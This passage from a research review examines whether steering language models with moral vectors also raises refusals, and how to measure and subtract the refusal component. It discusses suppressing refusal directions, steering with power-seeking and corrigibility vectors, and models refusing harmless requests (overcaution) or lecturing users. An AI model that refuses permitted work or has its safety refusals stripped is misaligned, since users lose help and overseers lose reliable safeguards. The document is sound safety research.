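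Even if that difference is real, its cause is unknown. Llama and OLMo-3 have different developers, training data and tokenizers, and either the pretraining or the refusal training could be responsible. Reblitz-Richardson suggests changing one thing at a time, such as by training a single base model with and without reasoning. Running the patching test on the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained to refuse in different ways would show whether the training method changes how much refusal uses moral content.

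## Testing the overlap in behavior

Patching experiments measure refusal from a model's activations, and those measurements can mislead. Reblitz-Richardson found an example in GPT-OSS-20B, where he began the model's written reasoning with an argument about the request. Arguing that a harmless request was harmful made the model refuse in seven cases out of seven. Arguments that played down the harm in other requests reduced refusals, and the model's position along the refusal direction shifted as expected. But about one random direction in five showed a shift at least as large, so the shift was little evidence about refusal in particular, and the model's replies were much clearer evidence.

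Researchers can test behavior both ways, by steering toward ethics and counting refusals, or by altering refusal and checking the model's moral judgments.

### Whether moral vectors raise refusals

Hu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their virtue-minus-vice vectors and ran two safety tests, HarmBench and XSTest. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, while the XSTest prompts they used only sound harmful. A vector that was mostly refusal should improve results on HarmBench and worsen them on XSTest.

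Their main method, Adaptive Moral Fusion, adds the vectors only when a prompt seems to call for them. A probe estimates the probability P_f that the prompt expresses the vice of each moral foundation f. The strength of that foundation's vector is then

$$\alpha_f = \lambda \max(0,\; P_f - 0.2)$$

where λ is a fixed scale. If the probe gives cruelty a probability of 0.5 and cheating 0.3, the method adds the care vector at 0.3λ and the fairness vector at 0.1λ, and leaves out the other three.

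With this method, the model gave harmful answers to 19.66% of the HarmBench requests and wrongly refused 2.00% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Both rates were lower than without steering. Hu and colleagues give the unsteered rates only in a chart, but Kwon and colleagues' figure of 93.6% compliance for the same model suggests that it normally fails to help with about 6% of XSTest's safe prompts.

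The drop in wrong refusals is good evidence that an ethics vector is not just a refusal vector. The HarmBench result is weaker evidence, because the method adds the vector only to prompts that look vicious. A pure refusal vector added this way would also make the model refuse more harmful requests without affecting most harmless ones.

Hu and colleagues also tried adding one moral vector, or the average of all five, to every prompt. This also improved both scores, but by less. A fixed vector gives every prompt the same direct push along the refusal direction, so that push alone can't raise refusals on one test and lower them on the other. One explanation is that later layers respond to the vector differently depending on the prompt, as they might if it carried moral content. Another is that safe answers, rather than refusals, replaced the harmful ones. When asked to promote a cleaning product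 made from bleach and vinegar, the model under Adaptive Moral Fusion gave a safe and informative answer, warning that the mixture produces toxic chlorine gas. But when asked for help with a cyberattack, it gave a stock refusal with no moral reasoning.

When Hu and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.2, so that the method intervened more often, wrong refusals on XSTest increased. They compared thresholds with each other, not with the unsteered model, so the rate may still have been below that model's. But the increase suggests that moral vectors can cause unnecessary refusals when researchers apply them too freely.

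In a separate test, the model completed neutral openings, such as one about an elderly woman dropping her groceries, while Hu and colleagues varied the strength of each vector. GPT-5 then classified the completions as virtuous, vicious or neutral. These are the virtuous shares:

| Vector | Strength -2 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 88% | 92% |
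| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 66% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 69% | 61% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 81% | 87% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 81% | 90% |

The virtuous share passed 85% for only three of the five foundations, although Hu and colleagues write that it did so across the foundations. For loyalty, doubling the strength made the completions less virtuous and more often neutral, which a test at a single strength would have missed. The classification also has no category for refusals, so a refusal to continue a story about betrayal could have been counted as virtuous or neutral. That would suit the goal in their opening diagram, where an immediate refusal is the intended result, but it makes the numbers less useful for separating ethics from refusal.

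Yu and colleagues tested moral steering in far more models, but with a measure that can't detect refusals. They gave 14 models a questionnaire about moral values while steering with the vector for each of five moral foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, that foundation's score rose almost linearly with steering strength. The strengths ranged from -20% to 20% of the typical length of the activations at the chosen layer.

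Chat training changed how strongly steering affected answers. The change in answers per unit of steering strength rose from 0.41 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 1.42 in the chat version, and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but fell by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models. In the Llama chat model, the strongest steering moved answers by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The authority vector had less than a fifth of the care vector's effect in that model at the same absolute strength.

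The score is the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. It therefore depends only on the ratings' relative probabilities, not on how likely the model is to write something else. Suppose the five ratings together have a probability of 0.95 before steering and 0.10 afterward, because the model has become likely to begin with "I can't". If their relative probabilities stay the same, the score doesn't change. The steering results show that moral vectors change moral answers, but not whether they also raise refusals. Anyone repeating the experiment could record the total probability of the five ratings, which requires no extra model runs, and see whether it falls.

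Siu and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they steered refusal, hallucination and bias, and measured morality only to check for side effects. They also left out steering toward refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything.

### Scoring refusal, moralizing and moral reasoning separately

A single score for "ethical behavior" would mix up replies that a user would find very different. These are five possible replies to the landlord who wants a firm letter to a late-paying tenant:

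| Reply | Refusal | Moralizing | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | No | No | No |
| Writes the letter, then adds that housing is a basic need | No | Yes | No |
| Says only that it can't help | Yes | No | No |
| Declines and lectures the landlord about power | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Writes the letter, but explains that it left out a threat of eviction because the rent is only two weeks late | No | No | Yes |

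The best measure of refusal is how much of the task the reply leaves undone. Searching for stock phrases is easier but less reliable, since a model can apologize and then help, or avoid the task without apologizing. Moralizing means passing unrequested moral judgment on the user or the request, so giving a moral opinion in answer to a moral question doesn't count. For moral reasoning, the scorer should check whether the reply identifies considerations specific to the case, weighs them where they conflict, and reaches a conclusion that follows from them.

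One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows why refusal and moralizing should be measured separately. An XSTest prompt asks why llamas shouldn't be allowed to sit on the same airplane as white people. The unsteered model refused to discuss racial segregation. The steered model pointed out that llamas are animals and that the claim is false, but added that it could be seen as hate speech. Steering removed a refusal but may have introduced some moralizing. If we counted only refusals, we would score this change as pure improvement.

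Existing scales often combine the categories. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored replies on 67 behaviors, including refusal strictness. Replies score high on refusal strictness if they decline, redirect or heavily qualify the answer, so a helpful reply with a long warning can look like a partial refusal. None of the 67 behaviors is moralizing or moral judgment.

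Their results also give reason for caution about using AI models as judges. Scores from two models of different families had a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated replies without seeing the AI scores, the correlation with the AI judge reached their target of 0.70 for only 4 of 15 behaviors. Scales for moralizing and moral reasoning are at least as subjective, so AI scores on them need to be checked against ratings from several people before anyone relies on them.

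### Whether altering refusal changes moral judgment

Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. They tested the models on short dilemmas from the ETHICS dataset and counted how often each model picked the answer that people had labeled correct. They describe the damage as severe in Llama-3.1-8B and negligible in Qwen2.5-7B.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar difference. When he suppressed refusal in Llama, its accuracy on moral judgments fell from 0.75 to 0.604, and stronger suppression consistently lowered it further. Suppressing random directions in the same way left accuracy at 0.747 ± 0.007. In OLMo-3, suppressing refusal cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but lowered accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.73. He reports no such entanglement in Qwen. His explanation is that Llama's refusal uses broad moral content, as the patching results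 suggested.

Llama is the affected model in both studies, but its accuracy drops by 15 percentage points in his study, compared with 26 in the other. Part of the gap may be due to selection, because the 26% is the largest effect across several models and five ways of steering, and the largest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. The studies also used different moral questions and altered the models in different ways.

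To guard against general damage, Siu and colleagues discarded any intervention that changed the model's next-word predictions on everyday instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, the side effects often more than doubled. But the filter can't show whether some other change of the same size would have hurt moral judgment just as much. Reblitz-Richardson tested this more directly with random directions.

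Random directions may still be too weak a control. In SteeringSafety, steering shifted Llama's social behavior and its moral and political answers by more than 10% on average, whichever behavior it targeted, compared with about 5% in the other models. One intervention meant to reduce hallucination left Llama less moral and less inclined to refuse. Llama's moral judgment might therefore be sensitive to many meaningful directions, of which refusal is only one. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain these shifts, because scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2%. A better control would remove several unrelated but meaningful directions, such as those for formality or the language of the request, and test whether moral accuracy falls as far.

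A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether a model has become worse at telling wrong acts from acceptable ones or less willing to condemn acts in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose half of the acts in a test are wrong, and a model condemns 75% of the wrong acts and 25% of the acceptable ones, for an accuracy of 0.75. In the theory's standard form, a model with the same ability but much less willingness to condemn might condemn 22% of the wrong acts and 2% of the acceptable ones. Its accuracy would be about 0.60, almost the same as Llama's after suppression.

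So Llama may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or just less likely to answer "wrong". The second would be unsurprising if the refusal direction promotes negative answers in general, as the reply-inversion experiments weakly suggested. Reporting accuracy separately for wrong and acceptable acts would distinguish the two. Only a loss of ability would suggest that moral judgment depends on something it shares with refusal.

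Siu and colleagues' tentative explanation is superposition, in which models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so directions for different concepts have to share components. If that is right, one might expect the most damage where the refusal and judgment directions overlap most. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements show the opposite pattern. The absolute cosine between the two directions is 0.32 in Qwen, where moral judgment seems to have survived, and 0.08 in Llama, where it suffered most. This could be a coincidence with so few models, but so far cosine has not predicted behavior well.

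### Whether cosine predicts side effects

Ong and colleagues tested that prediction with difference-in-means vectors for their 67 behaviors, which include thoroughness, empathy and humor, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behavior. The researchers steered with each vector at five strengths and sampled four replies per strength to each of 96 prompts. An AI judge scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers measured a vector's side effect on a behavior as the slope of that behavior's score against steering strength.

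Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a small control experiment, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

The researchers then tested how well the cosine between two vectors predicted this variation for behaviors left out of the fitting. It explained 6% of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. They also tried several adjusted versions, including one that corrects for all the vectors pointing in broadly the same direction. The best version explained at most 23%. The best version for Qwen was not the best for the Gemma models, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

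One reason is that side effects often depend on which behavior a researcher steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't represent this pattern because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

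A toy model shows how the asymmetry arises. Suppose an ethics vector is e = (0, 1), a refusal vector is r = (1, 0), and the later layers multiply the activations by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding e changes the later activations by We = (0.5, 1). If the model refuses more when the first number is higher, steering toward ethics raises refusals. Adding r changes them by Wr = (1, -0.5), so steering toward refusal lowers the second number, which represents ethics. The cosine between e and r is zero both times. In general, the effect of steering along v on a behavior that the model reads along q is

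$$q \cdot (Wv)$$

and nothing forces this to stay the same when the two behaviors swap roles. Cosine leaves out W, and it uses the direction that changes a behavior in place of the direction that a later layer reads, which needn't be the same.

Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3 may include a real example. Suppressing refusal left moral judgment nearly unchanged, but removing the judgment direction raised refusals by 0.12. The increase is surprising because if disapproval caused OLMo's refusals, removing the direction that separates approval from disapproval should have lowered them. No one could have predicted this from the cosine of 0.10 between the two directions.

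Cosine was a poor predictor of a vector's effect on refusal in particular. Ong and colleagues tested whether each vector's cosine with the refusal direction correlated with its measured effect on refusal strictness. In three analyses of 26 vectors in Gemma-3-4B, the correlations were 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05. With the full sets of vectors, they were -0.09 in Gemma-3-4B, -0.10 in Gemma-3-12B and -0.02 in Qwen. When the researchers allowed for the different range of strengths that each vector could tolerate, the upper ends of the 95% intervals were between 0.06 and 0.19. This rules out a correlation strong enough to be useful as a safety check, though it doesn't prove that the correlation is zero. A vector with a low cosine with refusal can therefore still change how often the model refuses.

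This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that alignment with the refusal direction predicted changes in safety behavior in five of six models, but the two studies measured different things. Ong and colleagues used everyday and borderline prompts and a broad measure of refusal that includes warnings, and they note that their tests don't cover resistance to jailbreaks. Cosine may predict changes in how models respond to clearly harmful requests better than changes in how they respond to harmless ones. Harmless requests are the relevant test for an ethics vector that makes a model preachy.

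Cosine has some predictive value. In the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest side effects, Ong and colleagues found that it gave the right sign 66 to 75% of the time. Their forecasting method estimates W from ordinary text, trains a probe to detect each behavior, and combines the two as in the formula above. It was right in 68 to 78% of the cases it flagged, but its advantage over cosine was too small to be statistically clear. It was better than cosine at ranking a vector's side effects from most positive to most negative, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 compared with 0.14 to 0.28. Repeating the measurements would give correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, so both methods miss most of what a researcher could learn by steering the model and reading the replies.

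The size of a side effect depended more on the behavior measured than on the vector. Some behaviors change under almost any steering, so a rise in refusals under an ethics vector means more if other vectors don't cause a similar rise in the same model. Much of the remaining variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors made replies either more elaborate or more terse. An ethics vector that only lengthens replies could make the model's moral reasoning look better. But none of the vectors was explicitly moral, so the study doesn't show how large the side effects of ethics vectors usually are.

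### A minimal test

A researcher with an ethics vector and a refusal direction from the same model could run the following test, which needs no harmful prompts:

1. Collect three sets of harmless prompts. One should have no moral content, such as questions about yoga. Another should consist of moral questions that are safe to answer, such as whether to return extra change to a cashier. The third should contain legitimate requests that involve some conflict, such as the landlord's letter. To detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 7% with 80% power, each set needs roughly 270 prompts per condition, or fewer if the analysis compares replies to the same prompts.
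2. Steer at five or more strengths, including zero and both signs, and express them as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Yu and colleagues stayed within 20%, where scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. The safe range differs between models and vectors, so the researcher should stop where fluency or general ability starts to decline.
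3. Repeat the steering with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and tokens, drawn to match the spread of the model's activations. Nineteen is the minimum for a p-value of 0.05. Reblitz-Richardson's work shows why this step matters. Steering Llama along a harm direction reversed 23% of its judgments in one experiment, but none when he steered with equal lengths and compared the result with a random direction.
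4. Steer with the refusal direction at a strength that gives the same direct push, which is the ethics vector's strength times its cosine with refusal. If both vectors raise refusals by about the same amount, the refusal component is enough to explain the effect. If the ethics vector raises them much more, later layers are probably turning some of its other content into refusal.
5. Score refusal, moralizing and moral reasoning separately, with scorers who don't know which vector produced each reply. Compare replies of similar length when scoring moral reasoning.

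The safe moral questions are the most informative set because they are full of moral content but give the model no reason to refuse. Steering with a vector that carries moral content should change the model's answers, while steering with one that carries refusal should stop it from answering. The landlord's letter is harder to interpret because it is a borderline request. If refusals also rise on the yoga questions, and by more than with the random directions, moral content is unlikely to be the cause.

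## Taking the refusal component out of an ethics vector

If an ethics vector makes a model refuse too often, researchers can subtract its refusal component and steer with the remainder, which may still be useful. In most tests so far, this kind of subtraction has removed only a small part of the unwanted effect, and none of those tests used moral vectors.

### The subtraction

Let v be the ethics vector and r the refusal direction, both of length 1 and from the same layer. The cleaned vector is

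$$v_{\perp} = v - (r \cdot v)\, r$$

If the ethics vector is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and the refusal direction is r = (1, 0, 0), their cosine is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5r from v leaves (0, 0.5, 0.71), which is perpendicular to r. This removes 25% of the squared length, so the remainder has a length of √0.75, or 0.87. Steering as strongly as before requires dividing the remainder by 0.87, which gives (0, 0.58, 0.82). The components other than refusal are then 15% larger than they were in v.

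| Cosine with refusal | Squared length removed | Length left | Increase in the rest after restoring length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2% | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.87 | 15% |
| 0.88 | 77% | 0.47 | 111% |

The last row uses the cosine between the "selfish user" vector and the refusal direction in Llama 2. When the overlap is that large, restoring the vector's original length after removing the refusal component more than doubles what is left, including noise and quirks of the dataset.

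If the researcher doesn't restore the cleaned vector's length, refusals may fall simply because the vector is shorter. A good control is to remove an equally large component along an unrelated direction. If the ethics vector v has a cosine of 0.5 with the refusal direction, the unrelated direction can be 0.5v plus 0.87 times a random unit vector perpendicular to v. After the researcher restores its length, the control is as far from the original as the cleaned vector, but its cosine with refusal is still about 0.43. If the cleaned vector causes fewer refusals than the control, removing the refusal component probably caused the difference.

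If the cosine is negative, removing the refusal component would tend to make the model refuse more than it did with the original vector.

### How much the subtraction has helped

Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness in six models, without restoring the vectors to their original length. They measured how much steering changed the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The subtraction shrank that change by 11% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, and by 15 to 25% in the others.

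These reductions are surprisingly small given how well cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted the changes. In Qwen2.5-14B, under one kind of attack prompt, that similarity explained 91% of the variation in the vectors' effects on safety, but removing the refusal component reduced the average change by only 16%. Vectors that overlap with this refusal direction probably also contain other components that affect refusal, which the subtraction doesn't remove.

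Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, repeated the test with the length restored. They used vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers to harmful requests, across seven settings with and without attack prompts:

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
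|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction subtracted | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction subtracted | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Subtracting the standard refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in Qwen2.5-14B, but only about 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15% in Llama.

The last row shows the paper's own method, CAST, which learns what to subtract. It starts from a random direction and adjusts it until the steered model is at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. The vector's effect on the trait must also stay close to the original, and refusals of harmless prompts must not become more likely. On average, the cleaned vectors kept 105% of the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama.

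CAST was designed for vectors that make a model refuse too little, but ethics vectors may make it refuse too much. A researcher could reverse the method's priorities by minimizing refusals of harmless moral questions, with refusals of harmful requests as the constraint. There don't seem to be any published attempts. CAST also needs far more data than subtracting the refusal component does. Li and Kasneci used 1,844 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 800 or 900 for each trait.

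### Refusal has more than one direction

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why the subtraction falls short. One is that refusal has several directions, so a vector perpendicular to one of them can still have a component along another. In the example above, suppose (0.5, 0.87, 0) also produces refusals. The original ethics vector has a cosine of 0.68 with this second direction. After the researcher subtracts r and restores the length, the cosine is still 0.5. Removing both directions would leave only (0, 0, 0.71), which has half the original squared length.

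This is compatible with the finding that a single direction is enough to control refusal, because several different directions can each be enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes cones of up to five dimensions, in which any mixture of the basis directions with positive weights controls refusal. It also reports that, in Gemma 2 2B, directions found by optimization balanced refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones at least as well as the standard difference-in-means direction. The standard direction may therefore not be the best one to subtract.

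Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why their 11 refusal directions had such similar effects despite the angles between them. They found a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, and many others specific to a style or subject. A direction built from all 11 kinds affected a much wider range of refusals than most directions built from a single kind. It may therefore be better for removing refusal from an ethics vector than a direction built only from harmful requests.

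Directions built from the safety dataset Sorry-Bench produced refusals that focused on moral judgments or professional disclaimers, while other directions produced replies about the model not being human. An ethics vector could therefore overlap more with directions that produce moralizing refusals than with the standard refusal direction.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B: refusals of harmful requests, and refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine of 0.252, so projecting one out of the other would leave 94% of the second direction's squared length. When the researchers added a harm-related direction on questions about the system prompt, the model still refused most of them, but words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal"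 rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1 to 2 for random directions. In a related experiment, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling language learning "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

A model may decline a harmless moral question by saying that, as an AI, it has no opinions. If such replies resemble refusals about the model itself, subtracting a harm-related refusal direction would barely affect them. However, Khindkar and Povarova built each direction from only ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine of 0.252 is a rough estimate.

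Other kinds of refusal have directions that are much closer together. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, using 213 purpose-written sets of four prompts matched in topic and format. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, including 0.71 in the same version of Gemma. Subtracting the component of one along the other would remove about 49 to 63% of its squared length. So the number of directions researchers find depends on which refusals they compare and how closely they match the prompts. The directions were closest a quarter to halfway through the network and differed more in the upper layers. A subtraction in the early or middle layers might therefore cover more kinds of refusal.

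For some refusals, nobody has found an adequate subspace to subtract. Wang and colleagues tried subspaces of up to five dimensions for refusals that come from an instruction to decline everything. In Llama-3.1-8B, using more than three dimensions helped little, and control remained partial. In Qwen2.5-3B, the larger subspaces made replies incoherent. Subspaces for safety refusals had little effect on these general refusals, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues built the safety subspaces from requests and the general ones from written replies.

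Steering vectors with low cosine similarity can still act through the same parts of a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* compares refusal vectors from three training methods, with cosines between them of 0.10 to 0.42. Projecting one of these vectors out of another would remove between 1% and 18% of the other's squared length. Yet the connections between model components that carried the vectors' effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more. An ethics vector could therefore still affect refusal through the same connections after its refusal component is removed.

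It might seem that a researcher should just subtract more dimensions. Li and Kasneci tried this with the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Learned dimensions subtracted | Change in unsafe answers (points) | Effect on power-seeking (0–10 scale) | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
| 1 | -6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| 2 | -8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
| 4 | -6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
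| 8 | -6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

All changes are relative to the unsteered model. Removing a second dimension improved safety slightly more but lost over half the intended effect, and removing four or eight worked no better than removing one. The lack of a steady trend suggests that some of the differences come from the optimization. These results cover only one vector in one model, but they give no reason to expect that removing more dimensions will work better.

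### Harm that later layers turn into refusal

The other reason Li and colleagues give is that later layers can recreate the refusal component. Harm is a likely source, since steering along a harm direction made Llama 3 refuse nearly all harmless requests. The cosine between the harm and refusal directions is 0.16, so subtracting refusal from a pure harm direction would remove less than 3% of its squared length. An ethics vector with a large harm component could therefore still cause refusals after its refusal component is removed.

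A researcher could also remove the harm direction, after making it perpendicular to refusal. But harm is half of the care foundation's contrast. A vector built from stories in which someone mocks a stranger's limp is partly a vector for people getting hurt. If its cosine with the harm direction were 0.7, the subtraction would remove 49% of its squared length. A loyalty vector might lose very little, so the resulting ethics vectors could still work for other moral concerns but fail for cruelty.

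The loss should be visible in behavior, such as the story completions that Hu and colleagues used to test their vectors. If removing the harm component weakened the effect of the care vector but not the effects of the authority and fairness vectors, the subtraction would probably have removed moral content that the researcher wanted to keep.

It may help to distinguish harmful requests from descriptions of harm. A direction that separates a request to embezzle from a request to handle money honestly may differ from one that separates a story about suffering from a story without it. Subtracting only the first from an ethics vector might leave intact the part that represents harm to victims. This is untested, and the two directions may be too similar to separate.

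Removing harm from an ethics vector may not be enough to separate it from refusal. In OLMo-3, about half of the moral subspace's effect on refusal remained after harm was removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal depends on broad moral content. If that is right, some of the ethical content in the vector would also make Llama refuse, and subtraction could not fully separate the two. Hu and colleagues' results are less discouraging, because their moral vectors reduced wrong refusals in the same model.

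### Alternatives to subtraction

A researcher can try to keep refusal out of the vector by choosing texts for the two sides of the contrast that are equally likely to cause a refusal. Kwon and colleagues used a similar method to build their vector for constructive replies. Both sides of the contrast were refusals, but one side also explained the danger and offered a safe alternative. Most of what the two sides shared, including the decision to refuse, should cancel out. They then subtracted the remaining refusal component.

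To build an ethics vector, a researcher could have the model answer the same harmless dilemmas twice, once weighing the considerations and once giving only a verdict, and discard any pair that contains a refusal. The main risk is that the vector would mostly make replies longer, so the two sets of answers should be similar in length. Pairs of moral and neutral stories also avoid refusals, but Reblitz-Richardson measured how much the vectors from those pairs overlap with the refusal direction, not how often a model refuses when steered with them.

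Another option is to steer only when a prompt calls for it, as Hu and colleagues did with Adaptive Moral Fusion. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, the unsteered model refused, while the steered one expressed sympathy and suggested a veterinarian. However, the method's threshold of 0.2 gave the best scores on HarmBench and XSTest, which they also used for their main results, so those results may be a little optimistic. Because the method responds to signs of vice, it could also steer the model strongly on a harmless question about whether a theft was justified, where a refusal would be unhelpful.

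*AlphaSteer* (2025) makes the condition part of the steering itself. Instead of adding a fixed vector, it adds

$$\Delta P h$$

where h is the activation, P is a projection that nearly cancels activations from ordinary prompts, and Δ is a learned matrix that turns what remains of malicious prompts into a push toward refusal. A researcher could in principle learn a push toward ethics instead, and choose P to cancel prompts with no moral content. This would protect questions about yoga, but not moral questions.

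*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) describes partial orthogonalization, which separates a direction for false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) from one for justified refusals without making them completely perpendicular. Subtracting only the false-refusal direction from an ethics vector might make the model more willing to discuss moral questions without changing how it responds to harmful requests.

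Adding an ethics vector at a later layer may not stop it from causing refusals. The reason to try is that in Llama, removing harmful content at layer 16 no longer lowered refusal. But adding harmful content at that layer still raised refusal, and an ethics vector that causes refusals may act in the same way. Hu and colleagues steered at layer 17, but they did not choose that layer to limit refusals.

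Changing where steering starts in the reply might work better. Li and Kasneci trained on only the first four tokens of replies to harmful requests, because refusals usually show up that early. A researcher could therefore begin steering at the fifth token, which should leave most refusal decisions unchanged. However, steering would then start too late to change a verdict in the opening words.

| Remedy | Tested on moral vectors? | Tested on other vectors? |
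|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the refusal direction | No | Yes, by Li and colleagues and by Li and Kasneci |
| Subtracting a learned direction | No | Yes, by Li and Kasneci |
| Partial subtraction | No | Yes, on refusal vectors |
| Contrasts balanced for refusal | Overlap only, by Reblitz-Richardson | Yes, by Kwon and colleagues |
| Conditional steering | Yes, by Hu and colleagues | Yes, in *AlphaSteer* |
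| Starting after the opening of the reply | No | No |

### What would count as success

A cleaned ethics vector should meet three conditions:

- Harmless moral questions: The model refuses fewer of them than with the original vector, and ideally no more than without steering.
- Moral effect: The vector changes the model's moral answers and reasoning as much as the original did.
- Harmful requests: The model refuses them at least as often as it does without steering. Comparing it with the original vector would be too strict, because that vector may have raised refusals of every kind.

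The moral effect is the hardest to compare fairly, because removing refusals changes which replies a researcher can score. Suppose the original vector makes the model refuse 30 of 100 moral questions and changes its verdict on 35 of the other 70, or 50%. With the cleaned vector, the model answers all 100 and changes its verdict on 42. The effect seems to have dropped to 42%, but verdicts on the 30 newly answered questions may be harder to change. The researcher should compare the two vectors on the 70 questions that the model answered both times.

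When Li and Kasneci cleaned the corrigibility vector in Llama again without the limit on false refusals, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 13 percentage points. Without the limit on the trait effect, the vector made the model less corrigible than it was with no steering. With neither limit, false refusals rose by 50 points, although the share of unsafe answers was the lowest of any version.

Hu and colleagues have come closest to meeting all three conditions with moral vectors. However, they used XSTest, which does not test moral questions, and they measured the effect on story completions only with fixed vectors.
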